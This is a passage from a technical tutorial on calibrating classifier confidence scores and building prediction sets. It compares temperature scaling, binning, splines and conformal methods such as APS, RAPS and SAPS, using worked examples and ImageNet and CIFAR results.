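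Recalibration lowers the estimated probability that the true answer is among the top two labels from 0.85 to 0.73, and among the top three from 0.93 to 0.85. A mass-threshold set with a 90% target now needs four labels instead of three.

Rescaling the logits doesn't change the order of the labels, so a fixed-K set keeps the same labels and contains the right answer as often as before. If the set of A and B contains the right answer 73% of the time after rescaling, it also did so before, when the network assigned the two labels a combined probability of 85%.

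More flexible corrections can reorder the labels, but they seem to make little difference to how often the top-K sets contain the true answer. Lorieul, Joly and Shasha (2021), in *Classification Under Ambiguity*, recalibrated a CIFAR-10 network whose best T was about 2.3. Temperature scaling cut the log loss on test images from 0.379 to 0.244. Averaged over K from 1 to 10, the top K labels missed the answer 1.28% of the time both before and after temperature scaling. The rate was 1.29% with vector scaling and 1.26% with matrix scaling, both of which can change the order.

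Lorieul and colleagues also tried sets that hold K labels on average instead of exactly K. Such a set includes every label whose score exceeds a threshold shared by all inputs. Changing the temperature can change these sets because it can reorder scores across inputs, but the average miss rate only fell from 0.88% to 0.87%. Averaging several networks significantly reduced the miss rates of both kinds of set, so it is the better first thing to try for improving the sets themselves, and not just the estimates of how often they contain the true label.

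### What one temperature cannot fit

At the best T, the derivative of the average loss is zero. With n calibration examples, this means that

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_{y_i}(x_i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_j(x_i)\, z_j(x_i)$$

The left side is the average logit of the true labels, and the right side is what that average would be if the scaled scores were correct. This single equation can hold even when the top score is too high and the second score is too low.

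For instance, suppose all inputs have the five logits of the example, and that A is right 54% of the time and B 25%. No single temperature T then corrects both the top score and the sum of the top two. At T = 1.5, the top score is right, but the top two scores sum to 0.73 instead of 0.79. Lowering T to about 1.22 corrects the sum but raises the top score to 0.62, which is 8 points too high.

The same thing happens in real networks, on a smaller scale. After temperature scaling, Gupta and colleagues measured a KS error of 0.92 points for the top score of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and 0.95 points for its second score. The error of the top-two sum was only 0.10 points, apparently because the two errors had opposite signs and cancelled. For a DenseNet-161 on ImageNet, the error was larger for the top-two sum (1.05 points) than for the top score (0.74 points).

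One remedy is to fit T to the set in question. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* does this for K = 1. It points out that the usual log loss depends on the score of the true label, so when the top label is wrong, fitting lowers the top score only indirectly. Its alternative treats each example as a yes-or-no question, whether the top label is right, and penalises a high top score directly when the answer is no. The idea extends to larger sets. Let h be 1 if the top K labels contain the answer and 0 if they don't, and use the loss

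$$-h \ln S_K - (1-h)\ln(1 - S_K)$$

Given how fast S_K changes with the scale of the logits, the best T then satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(S_K(x_i) - h_i\bigr)\bigl(\bar z_{\text{in}}(x_i) - \bar z_{\text{out}}(x_i)\bigr) = 0$$

where z̄_in and z̄_out are the score-weighted average logits inside and outside the set. The fit now balances claims against hits, with more weight on inputs whose top K labels stand out clearly from the rest. It still has only one number to adjust, so it can get the overall level right and leave errors in particular ranges of claims.

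### Vector and matrix scaling

Vector scaling gives each label its own multiplier and its own offset, so z_j becomes w_j z_j + c_j. Matrix scaling goes further and makes each new logit a weighted sum of all the old ones, plus an offset. Both use the log loss on calibration data, like temperature scaling, but they have many more numbers to fit:

| Method | Numbers to fit, 100 labels | Numbers to fit, 1,000 labels |
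|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 1 |
| Vector scaling | 200 | 2,000 |
| Matrix scaling | 10,100 | 1,001,000 |

Guo and colleagues calibrated a ResNet-110 on 5,000 CIFAR-100 images. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the top score from 16.5% to 1.3%, and vector scaling did equally well. Matrix scaling raised it to 25.5% because it overfitted the 5,000 images. Matrix scaling also raised the ECE from 9% to 21% on a dataset of 200 bird species, and it failed to converge on ImageNet.

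Later versions of matrix scaling penalise large offsets and any weight that links one label to another. This helps on CIFAR-100, but not much with 1,000 labels. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, the penalised version reduced DenseNet-161's top-two error on ImageNet only from 4.3 points to 3.4.

Guo and colleagues found that vector scaling gave almost equal multipliers for all labels, which made it nearly the same as temperature scaling. Panchenko and colleagues offer an explanation. Late in training, a network's logits tend towards a symmetrical pattern in which the true label's logit exceeds the others by the same amount whichever label is true, and the other logits are all equal. Only the size of the whole pattern can then vary. Training keeps increasing it, and dividing the logits by T reduces it again. This pattern describes the logits on training examples, so it is at best an approximation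 for new ones.

Some labels may still need more shrinking than others, so Panchenko and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each predicted class. Each input's logits still share one T, so the candidate sets don't change. For a classifier that sorts scanned documents into 16 types, this lowered the top score's ECE by 27% compared with a single temperature. For a CIFAR-10 network the reduction was 13%, but the spread between test folds was larger than that.

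Vector and matrix scaling change the candidate sets, occasionally for the better. The small LeNet-5's accuracy on CIFAR-100 test images rose from 33.6% to 36.4% with vector scaling and to 37.6% with penalised matrix scaling. For the DenseNet-161 on ImageNet, vector scaling lowered accuracy from 77.1% to 76.7%. An analyst who uses either method has to remeasure the hit rate on the new sets.

### Small added layers

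Rahimi and colleagues put a small neural network between the logits and the softmax. Its layers, called g-layers, compute a function g that turns the old logits into new ones. They prove that if g has the lowest possible log loss of any function of the logits, averaged over all inputs the classifier will ever receive, then the resulting scores are fully calibrated and every top-K sum is exact.

The proof reuses the argument about the minimum of the log loss, with the logits taking the place of the image. Consider all inputs with one particular list of logits z. The scores with the lowest average loss for this group are the true frequencies of the labels within it:

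$$p_j = P(Y = j \mid z)$$

Averaging over all lists of logits that produce the same scores, as in the earlier proof for top-K sums, then gives full calibration.

The theorem requires much less than a perfect classifier. The added layers only need to learn the best function of ten logits, whereas finding the best function of all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image is infeasible. The original network doesn't have to be good either. If its logits carried no information, the best g would output how common each label is, which is calibrated even though it doesn't help tell images apart.

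Rahimi and colleagues freeze the trained network, collect its logits on the calibration data, and train the added layers on those logits with the true labels. They initialize these layers to leave the logits unchanged, so training starts from the original scores. Training usually takes less than a minute.

Temperature scaling is the special case in which g only divides the logits by a constant. A more flexible g can get closer to the minimum the theorem requires, but a finite calibration set gives only an estimate of where that minimum is. Rahimi and colleagues found that large added layers were easy to calibrate on the calibration images but did less well on test images, just as the original network had looked well calibrated on its training data. They advise using few layers, a penalty on large weights and a fairly large calibration set.

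Their results for the top score show no steady benefit from adding layers. For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling left a KS error of 1.5 points. One added layer left 1.4 points, two left 1.6, three left 0.5 and four left 1.3. For a DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling left 0.9 points and five added layers left 1.4. Among the versions with added layers, the one with three had the lowest error for both networks, but anyone who picks the number of layers by test error is again selecting partly on noise and would need further data to confirm the choice.

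### Correcting the sum with bins

Alternatively, the analyst can leave the scores unchanged and correct only their top-K sum. For a fixed K, the analyst pairs each calibration example's sum with a hit or a miss, as when measuring the calibration error, and fits a curve that maps the sum to the observed hit rate. This problem has one input and two possible outcomes, however many labels there are. Panchenko and colleagues call the method "reduced sum-k calibration".

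Histogram binning is the simplest way to fit the curve. The analyst sorts the pairs into bins by their claim and replaces every claim in a bin with the bin's hit rate. Suppose 1,000 calibration examples with K = 2 fall into five bins as follows:

| Top-two sum | Examples | Average claim | Hits | Corrected claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.62 | 200 | 0.55 | 104 | 0.52 |
| 0.62 to 0.78 | 200 | 0.71 | 128 | 0.64 |
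| 0.78 to 0.90 | 200 | 0.85 | 148 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 to 0.97 | 200 | 0.94 | 170 | 0.85 |
| Above 0.97 | 200 | 0.99 | 188 | 0.94 |

The running example has a top-two sum of 0.85, which falls in the third bin and is corrected to 0.74. The correction is 3 points in the bottom bin, 11 in the middle and 5 at the top. But sums of 0.79 and 0.89 are in the same bin, so both also become 0.74, and that value is estimated from 200 examples, with a standard error of 3 points.

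Gupta and Ramdas prove that histogram binning gives calibrated claims whatever distribution the data come from, as long as the calibration examples and the later inputs are independent draws from it. It doesn't matter how bad the original scores were. The reason is that a binned claim is just a measured frequency. If the analyst fixes the B bins in advance and each holds n_b examples, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, limits the chance that any bin's hit rate is off by more than ε:

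$$P(\text{some bin is off by more than } \varepsilon) \le 2B\, e^{-2 n_b \varepsilon^2}$$

For five bins, an error of at most 5 percentage points, and a 95% chance of success, this requires about 1,060 examples per bin, or 5,300 in all. The inequality covers the worst case, a hit rate of 50%. If the true hit rates are near 90%, about 240 examples per bin are enough.

Temperature scaling has no such guarantee, since dividing the logits by a constant may not be the right correction. Binning also makes the result easier to check. The corrected probabilities take only B different values, so an analyst can compare each value with its hit rate on test data without grouping nearby values. Such grouping can hide errors.

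Calibration needs more data as K increases because misses become rarer. When the top K labels contain the answer 98% of the time, a bin of 200 examples has about four misses, give or take two, so the estimated miss rate could easily be 1% or 3%. The corrected confidence is still within a percentage point or so of the truth, but for a user who cares about misses, the estimate varies threefold.

Knowing the hit rate for each pair of labels would be even better, because the top-two sum may be too high for some pairs and too low for others. Gupta and Ramdas use separate bins for each predicted label when K = 1. With K = 2 and 100 labels, there are 4,950 possible pairs, and most would have one calibration example or none.

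Before calibration was reduced to a single yes-or-no question, people usually fitted one curve per label. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* shows that with 25,000 ImageNet examples, each of the 1,000 curves has only about 25 positive cases. Panchenko and colleagues found that calibrating the top score with a single set of bins, instead of one per label, lowered the ECE from 1.8% to about 0.5% for the document classifier and from 1.8% to about 0.6% for the CIFAR-10 network.

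Temperature scaling doesn't always benefit from the same reduction. For a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, Panchenko and colleagues found that a temperature fitted to the yes-or-no version left an ECE of more than 13%, compared with 2.6% for ordinary temperature scaling. Unlike binning, which can follow whatever curve the data show, temperature scaling can only adjust the confidence scores in one particular way.

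### Isotonic regression and splines

Isotonic regression derives its bins from the data. It fits the non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared error, on the reasonable assumption that a higher claimed probability shouldn't mean a lower hit rate. The procedure sorts the examples by claimed probability, treats each as its own block, and merges neighbouring blocks whenever the later one has a lower hit rate. For example, if four examples with claimed probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are a miss, a hit, a miss and a hit, their recalibrated probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

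The ends of this small curve show the method's weakness, since one hit at the top is enough to produce a corrected claim of 1. With thousands of examples the blocks are usually larger, but the highest claims can still be corrected to exactly 1 if the last stretch contains no misses. Guo and colleagues found that histogram binning usually beat isotonic regression, even though isotonic regression can produce any non-decreasing curve. They fitted a separate curve for each label, which would have made the shortage of data worse.

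Gupta and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve, using the running totals behind their KS error. They sort the n calibration examples by top-K sum and plot the running count of hits, divided by n, against the fraction of examples counted so far. The slope at any point is the hit rate there. If the count rises from 600 to 640 between the 700th and the 750th of 1,000 examples, the graph climbs 0.04 over a width of 0.05, so its slope is 0.8, meaning that 80% of those 50 sets contained the answer.

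The raw graph is a staircase, so Gupta and colleagues fit a cubic spline to it, a chain of cubic curves joined smoothly at a few points (14 for top-two sums). To correct a new score, they find its place among the sorted calibration scores and take the slope of the spline there as the corrected score. Neighbouring scores then get slightly different corrections, unlike in a histogram. Gupta and colleagues don't force the slope to stay between 0 and 1 or to keep rising, so a careful user would check both.

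### Errors after correction

Gupta and colleagues compared these methods on top-two sums. They used 5,000 calibration images for CIFAR and 25,000 for ImageNet, and measured the KS error on separate test images. The figures are percentage points:

| Dataset | Network | Uncorrected | Temperature | Vector | Penalised matrix | Spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 1.8 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
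| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-32 | 1.8 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 14.3 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 1.43 | 0.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-40 | 15.9 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 2.21 | 0.72 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet-5 | 14.7 | 0.79 | 1.25 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet | DenseNet-161 | 4.3 | 1.05 | 0.87 | 3.37 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 4.9 | 1.17 | 0.78 | 4.09 | 0.25 |

For the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling removes 94% of the error in the top-two sum by fitting a single number. Most of the error therefore came from the scale of the logits, as expected, since training enlarges them. Splines do better than temperature scaling on 8 of the 13 networks in the full comparison and worse on the other five.

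Many of these differences are too small to mean much. With 10,000 test images, even perfectly calibrated scores near 0.9 would show a KS error of about 0.4 points by chance. The correction is also noisy, because a 90% hit rate estimated from 5,000 calibration images has a standard error of 0.4 points. The best CIFAR-100 results are therefore about as low as such an experiment could show. ImageNet had more images, so chance would account for only about 0.2 points, and the splines' lead over temperature scaling there is probably real.

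The two ImageNet networks had five times as much calibration data as the others, and extra data helps a flexible curve more than it helps a single number. So although their results suggest that splines are better with many labels and temperature scaling with few, the difference may come from the amount of data instead.

### When separate curves disagree

A calibration curve for K = 2 doesn't apply to K = 3, so an application that shows lists of different lengths needs several curves, and these can contradict each other. In the binning example, the top two labels, A and B, had a corrected probability of 0.74. Adding the third label, C, brings the softmax sum to 0.93. Suppose the analyst also bins the top-three sums, and the bin around 0.93 has 144 hits out of 200. The corrected probability for A, B and C is then 0.72, which is lower than for A and B alone and implies a probability of −0.02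 for C.

Each curve may be right for its own group of inputs, since the inputs with a top-two sum between 0.78 and 0.90 are not the same as those with a top-three sum near 0.93. But a user who sees the figures from both curves for one input will notice that they can't both be true. Raising the figure for three labels to 0.74 removes the contradiction but overstates the chance in the group where 0.72 was correct. Scores corrected as a whole list never have this problem, because adding a label always adds a positive number to the sum.

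Panchenko and colleagues show how to turn a corrected sum back into a full list of probabilities, by dividing it equally among the K labels in the set and dividing the remainder equally among the others. With a corrected sum of 0.74, A and B would get 0.37 each, and C, D and E about 0.09 each. The sum has to be at least K/m, here 0.4, or the labels outside the set would get higher probabilities than those inside. If the sum falls below K/m for a fraction δ of inputs, and the curve has an error of ε on the rest, the new list's top-K error is at most ε + δ.

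The new list gives the right total but no longer distinguishes A from B. Dividing the probability in proportion to the original scores would give B 0.13 and C 0.14, so C would replace B in the top two and the corrected sum would no longer be for the top two. For most uses it is simpler to keep the original ranking and print the corrected sum next to it.

Mass-threshold sets need their own calibration curve. The analyst has to build sets by the same rule on the calibration data, record each set's total score and whether the set contains the true answer, and fit the curve to those pairs. A set built for a 90% target might then have a corrected probability of 0.83. This figure is more accurate, but it is still below the user's target, and adding labels until it reaches 0.90 would change the rule the curve depends on.

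### Newer methods

*Probability Bounding* (Atarashi, Oyama and colleagues, 2026) puts a floor and a ceiling on the scores and chooses both by minimising the log loss on calibration data. Suppose the floor is 0.05 and the ceiling 0.55. In the five-label example, A falls from 0.70 to 0.55 and E rises from 0.03 to 0.05. B, C and D share the remaining 0.40 in their old proportions, which gives them 0.22, 0.12 and 0.06. The claimed chance that the top two labels include the true one becomes 0.77. If all of an input's scores already lie within the bounds, they don't change, whereas temperature scaling changes every input's scores unless they are all equal.

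A ceiling can produce ties because several labels can reach it. Atarashi and colleagues say the ceiling should exceed 1/(K+1), so that K+1 labels can't all reach it without their scores adding up to more than 1. Labels can also tie at the floor when one label takes nearly all of the score, so a program should pick the candidate set from the original logits.

Their tests cover the top score only. These are the ECEs in percentage points, averaged over ten runs:

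| Dataset and network | Uncorrected | Bounds alone | Temperature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-50 | 21.5 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 7.8 | 6.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 Newsgroups, text network | 29.0 | 12.0 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Temperature scaling still provides most of the improvement in calibration, despite nine years of competing methods. Bounds alone did not improve the ViT-B/16's calibration because its top scores were slightly too low. A common floor can't raise them because it is at most 1/m, where m is the number of scores, and the top score is always at least 1/m.

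Letting the temperature depend on the input gave a larger gain in the same tests. A small extra model sets T for each image, and because all of that image's logits share the same T, their ranking doesn't change. This cut the error on TinyImageNet from 2.6 to 1.5 points, or to 1.4 with bounds added. On CIFAR-100 the error fell from 1.5 to 1.3 points, and adding bounds raised it slightly.

*h-calibration* (2025) bases its fitting objective on a maximum error h. It proves that if the predicted probability is within h of the true probability for every input, it is also within h on average over all inputs with the same predicted probability. It applies this result to the top score and to each label's score, and the same averaging step would work for the sum of the top K scores. Requiring the bound for every input is stricter than calibration, which allows an overestimate for one input to offset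 an underestimate for another.

Scores that are already well calibrated are sometimes best left uncorrected. On Reuters, a collection of news articles, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.85% before correction and 0.91% after temperature scaling. Of the six methods they tried, only vector scaling improved on the original scores. Similarly, *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* reports an ECE of only 0.5 points for TabPFN's uncorrected top-five sums. A hit rate of 98% measured on 500 calibration examples would have a standard error of 0.6 points, so a correction could easily add more error than it removed.

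## Conformal prediction: choosing the set to reach a guaranteed rate

Conformal prediction chooses sets to reach a target rate, such as 90%, whereas recalibration only corrects the probability attached to a mass-threshold set. It leaves the softmax scores unchanged and adjusts the total score at which it stops adding labels until the sets contain the true answer often enough on calibration data. In an example from Angelopoulos and colleagues, sets with a total score of 93% contain the answer 90% of the time, so the analyst uses 93% as the cut-off for new inputs.

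Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). In the general version that paper describes, the analyst tries each possible label for a new input and retrains the model with the input and that label added to the data. Retraining a large network for every label is impractical, so most applications use split conformal prediction, which trains the network once and sets the threshold using separate calibration data.

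### The procedure

The analyst chooses a permitted miss rate α, such as 0.1 for a 90% target, and a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is a number saying how badly label y fits input x. One minus the softmax score of y is the simplest choice. The rest is mechanical:

1. Run the network on the n calibration examples and compute the nonconformity score of each example's true label.
2. Sort these n scores from lowest to highest.
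3. Take the score in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q. The brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new input, compute the nonconformity score of every label and keep the labels that score at most q.

With 99 calibration examples and a 90% target, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. (Angelopoulos and colleagues write "largest" at this step in their pseudocode, but their formula requires the smallest.) If that score is 0.86, then 90 of the 99 true labels had a softmax score of at least 0.14, and the set for a new input contains every label with a softmax score of at least 0.14. In the five-label example, with softmax scores of 0.70, 0.15, 0.08, 0.04 and 0.03, the set contains A and B. An input with the flatter scores 0.35, 0.25, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08 gets three labels, and one whose top label scores 0.96 gets one.

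The n + 1 in the formula counts the new example along with the calibration examples. With 100 calibration examples and a 90% target, the formula selects the 91st smallest score, because the 90th would give an average coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%. With fewer than nine examples and the same target, it gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the set has to contain every label. For a 99% target, this happens with fewer than 99 examples.

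### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new example were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable, and so are photographs drawn without replacement from a fixed pool, even though those draws are not independent. Training examples are not exchangeable with new ones because the network has already fitted them.

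Take the true-label scores of all n + 1 examples, and suppose for now that no two are equal. Nothing distinguishes the new example from the others, so its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The new candidate set contains the true answer exactly when the true label's score is at most q, the k-th smallest calibration score. This is the same as saying that fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, or that it ranks among the k lowest of all n + 1. Therefore

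$$P(Y \in C(X)) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With 99 examples, the coverage is 90/100, exactly 90%. For other values of n, rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to it. Ties can only raise the coverage.

The proof does not depend on the network being accurate or calibrated. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case in which the nonconformity scores are random noise. The sets are then random samples of the label list, large enough to contain the answer at the promised rate. For ImageNet's 1,000 labels and a 90% target, each photograph's set would contain about 900 labels. These sets would be useless despite meeting the guarantee, so the method's practical value depends almost entirely on the nonconformity score.

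### How coverage varies with the calibration sample

The guaranteed 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration datasets and possible next inputs. Most users calibrate once and keep the threshold for thousands of inputs. Their calibration data is then fixed, so the coverage of their particular threshold may be above or below 90%.

The size of this variation follows from the same ranking argument. For any threshold, coverage is the fraction of all inputs whose true label scores at or below it. If each calibration score is converted to this fraction, the n results behave like n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the coverage of q is the k-th smallest of them. Statisticians call its distribution Beta(k, n + 1 − k), and its standard deviation is

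$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2\,(n+2)}}$$

For a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage across calibration samples is 3.0 percentage points with 99 examples and 0.95 points with 1,000. About 6% of calibration samples of size 99 give a threshold that covers less than 85% of new inputs, but this practically never happens with 1,000 examples. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 sufficient for most purposes, since coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%.

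Some applications have fewer than 1,000 examples. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who want a separate error estimate for each region of an aircraft, though every data point is costly. The paper argues that a guarantee of average coverage means little in such cases, and proposes a guarantee for the specific predictor the engineers will use.

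The Beta distribution shows how much higher the threshold must be for a guarantee of this kind. Suppose a user with 99 calibration examples wants at least 90% coverage from at least 95% of possible calibration samples. The threshold then has to be the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, which raises the average coverage to 95% and makes the sets larger. With 1,000 examples, moving from the 901st score to about the 916th is enough, and the average coverage rises only to 91.5%.

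Measuring coverage on test data adds noise. With 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 test examples, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, according to a formula that Angelopoulos and Bates give for finding programming errors. A result of 88% would be unremarkable, but 84% would suggest a bug or a difference between the calibration and test data.

### Five nonconformity scores

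All nonconformity scores carry the same guarantee, but they can produce very different sets. Let r be the rank of label y, with 1 for the highest softmax score, and let p₍₁₎, p₍₂₎ and so on be the sorted softmax scores. Five common choices are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Threshold:} \quad & 1 - p_{(r)} \\
\text{APS:} \quad & p_{(1)} + \dots + p_{(r-1)} + u\,p_{(r)} \\
\text{RAPS:} \quad & \text{APS} + \lambda \max(0,\; r - k_{\text{reg}}) \\
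\text{Rank:} \quad & r - 1 + u \\
\text{SAPS:} \quad & u\,p_{(1)} \text{ if } r = 1, \quad p_{(1)} + (r - 2 + u)\,\lambda \text{ if } r \ge 2
\end{aligned}
$$

APS stands for adaptive prediction sets, RAPS for the regularised version and SAPS for the sorted version. The number u is random, drawn evenly between 0 and 1 for each input. It counts only part of the label's own step, which lets the method hit its target instead of overshooting it, as the random dropping of the last label did for mass-threshold sets. Here are the scores for the five-label example, with u fixed at 1, λ at 0.1 and k_reg at 2:

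| Label | Softmax score | Threshold | APS | RAPS | Rank | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 2 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.03 | 3 | 0.90 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.17 | 4 | 1.00 |
| E | 0.03 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.30 | 5 | 1.10 |

Every column puts the labels in the same order for this input, but the columns differ in how they rank labels from different inputs against each other. Because a single threshold applies to all inputs, this ranking determines how many labels go into each input's set.

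The threshold score applies one softmax cut-off to every input. If the softmax scores match the true probabilities, no other score reaches the target with a smaller average set. Each input-label pair included adds one label to the total set size and adds that label's probability to the coverage. The smallest sets that reach 90% therefore include the most probable pairs first, across all inputs, and a common cut-off does exactly that. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the method tends to cover hard inputs too rarely and easy ones too often. It can also return an empty set, for example when ten labels all score 0.10 and the cut-off is 0.14.

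APS uses the running total of the softmax scores, so its sets are mass-threshold sets with a cut-off learned from data. If the network were fully calibrated, the APS scores of true labels would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the threshold for a 90% target would be very close to 0.90. A threshold of 0.93 therefore means that sets whose softmax scores add up to 90% contain the true label less than 90% of the time, while a threshold of 0.80 means that they contain it more than 90% of the time.

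RAPS adds a penalty of λ for every rank beyond k_reg. In the table, C's total rises from 0.93 to 1.03, so a threshold of 0.95 would now exclude it. After the penalty, the scores are no longer probabilities and can exceed 1. The guarantee still holds because the calibration scores include the same penalty.

The rank score ignores the softmax values altogether. Its threshold is the smallest K for which the top K labels contain the answer often enough in the calibration data, so it produces a conformal fixed-K set. Because K has to be a whole number, coverage would normally overshoot, and the random u corrects this by switching between two sizes. Huang, Xi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking*, derive the exact average size for unlimited calibration data. If A_K is the top-K accuracy and K is the first size at which it reaches 1 − α, the average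 size is

$$K - 1 + \frac{(1-\alpha) - A_{K-1}}{A_K - A_{K-1}}$$

If the top two labels contain the answer 87% of the time and the top three contain it 92% of the time, a 90% target requires an average set size of 2 + 0.03/0.05 = 2.6 labels. A random 60% of inputs get three labels and the rest get two, so an obvious photograph is as likely to get three labels as a confusing one.

Huang and colleagues propose a compromise, SAPS, which keeps the highest softmax score and replaces all the others with a constant λ. The true label tends to rank lower when the top score is low, so the top score indicates how hard an input is. Two inputs with top scores of 0.95 and 0.40 therefore get different sets, but the exact values of the 50th or 500th score have no effect.

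### Set sizes on ImageNet

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared several of these methods in their ImageNet experiment with mass-threshold sets, again after temperature scaling. At a 90% target, coverage was between 90.0% and 90.1% for every conformal method and network, but the average number of labels varied enormously:

| Network | Top-1 accuracy | APS | Fixed-K | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 19.7 | 2.42 | 2.00 |
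| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 10.4 | 2.63 | 2.11 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 16.2 | 5.72 | 4.43 |
| Inception | 69.5% | 89.1 | 6.30 | 5.32 |

For ResNet-152, APS sets contain almost four times as many labels as sets from a rule that ignores the softmax values. Little of this excess comes from the conformal correction, which added only 0.6 of a label to raise coverage by the last half point. The uncorrected mass-threshold sets already held 9.8 labels and covered 89.5%. APS sets also don't reliably shrink as the network improves. ResNeXt-101 is more accurate than ResNet-152 and has smaller fixed-K and RAPS sets, but its APS sets are nearly twice as large.

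The cause is the long tail of unlikely labels. Suppose ten plausible labels for a photograph have scores that add up to 0.92, and the other 990 share the remaining 0.08 equally. Each of those 990 has a score of about 0.00008, so a threshold of 0.95 adds about 370 of them to the set. The order of labels this far down is largely random. If the true labels of some calibration photographs fall deep in the tail, the APS threshold has to be higher to include them, and that higher threshold applies to every photograph.

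A few photographs account for much of APS's average set size. In one analysis of 20,000 photographs with ResNet-152, APS gave at most one label to 11,627 of them and more than 100 labels to 552. Those 552 sets add at least 2.8 labels to the average, which is more than the average set size of RAPS.

RAPS avoids this because the target doesn't require it to reach into the tail. ResNet-152's top five labels contain the answer 94% of the time, so a 90% target can be met without ever showing a sixth. The penalty makes deep labels expensive, and RAPS gets its coverage from second, third and fourth labels instead. With the penalty starting after the first rank, the average size for ResNet-152 falls quickly as λ grows:

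| λ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of labels | 11.2 | 7.0 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

Once λ reaches 0.05, its exact value hardly matters, but the rank at which the penalty starts does. If the penalty starts only after rank 50, the average set size never falls below 6.9.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also prove that a heavily penalised RAPS set can't be larger than the fixed-K set. Let K be the smallest size whose top-K sets reach the required coverage on the calibration data, and suppose λ is 1 and k_reg is no larger than K. A running total of softmax scores is at most 1, so a true label within the top K scores at most K − k_reg + 1. Enough calibration examples have such a label that the threshold can't exceed this value. The label ranked K + 1 has a penalty of K + 1 − k_reg in addition to its softmax total, so its score always exceeds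 the threshold. RAPS may include fewer than K labels when the top scores are high, which reduces its average set size. However, a strong penalty can worsen coverage within groups of inputs.

Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own data splits and found nearly the same set sizes for ResNet-152, with 10.5 labels for APS and 2.10 for RAPS. SAPS needed 1.92. Averaged over twelve classifiers, the sizes at a 90% target were 21.0 for APS, 3.3 for RAPS and 3.0 for SAPS. At 95%, they were 44.7, 8.6 and 7.6. Most of the improvement therefore comes from suppressing the tail, and the choice between RAPS and SAPS matters much less. On CIFAR-10, where there is no long tail, the averages at 90% were 1.97, 1.79 and 1.63.

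Keeping more softmax values in the score usually made SAPS sets larger. For ResNeXt-101, the sets held 1.80 labels on average when the score kept only the top value, and 2.42 when it kept the top five. Inception was an exception, with slightly smaller sets for two values than for one.

RAPS and SAPS need a value for λ, and the analyst should not choose it with the same examples that set the threshold. Picking the λ that gives the smallest sets on those examples would favour thresholds that are too low by chance. Huang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the calibration data to choose λ.

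### Stating the rate for a chosen K

Many applications instead limit the size of the set, and the developer wants to know how often it will contain the true answer. A screen may have room for only three diagnoses, or a botanist may be willing to compare a plant with at most five pictures. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) point out in *Backward Conformal Prediction* that estimating this rate is straightforward when K is the same for every input and the calibration examples are independent draws. The analyst only has to put a margin of error around the top-K accuracy on those examples.

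The number of hits follows a binomial distribution. Suppose the top three labels contain the answer for 930 of 1,000 calibration examples. The exact 95% interval for the inclusion probability is then 91.2% to 94.5%. The chance of 930 or more hits is 2.5% if the inclusion probability is at the lower end, and the chance of 930 or fewer is 2.5% if it is at the upper end. With 93 hits out of 100, the interval would be 86.1% to 97.1%.

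A user who needs only a lower limit can put the whole 5% on that side and state that the inclusion probability is at least 91.5%. Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier in the guarantee for histogram binning, also gives a valid interval, but a much wider one, from 88.7% to 97.3%. Even 300 examples without a miss support only a claim of "at least 99%".

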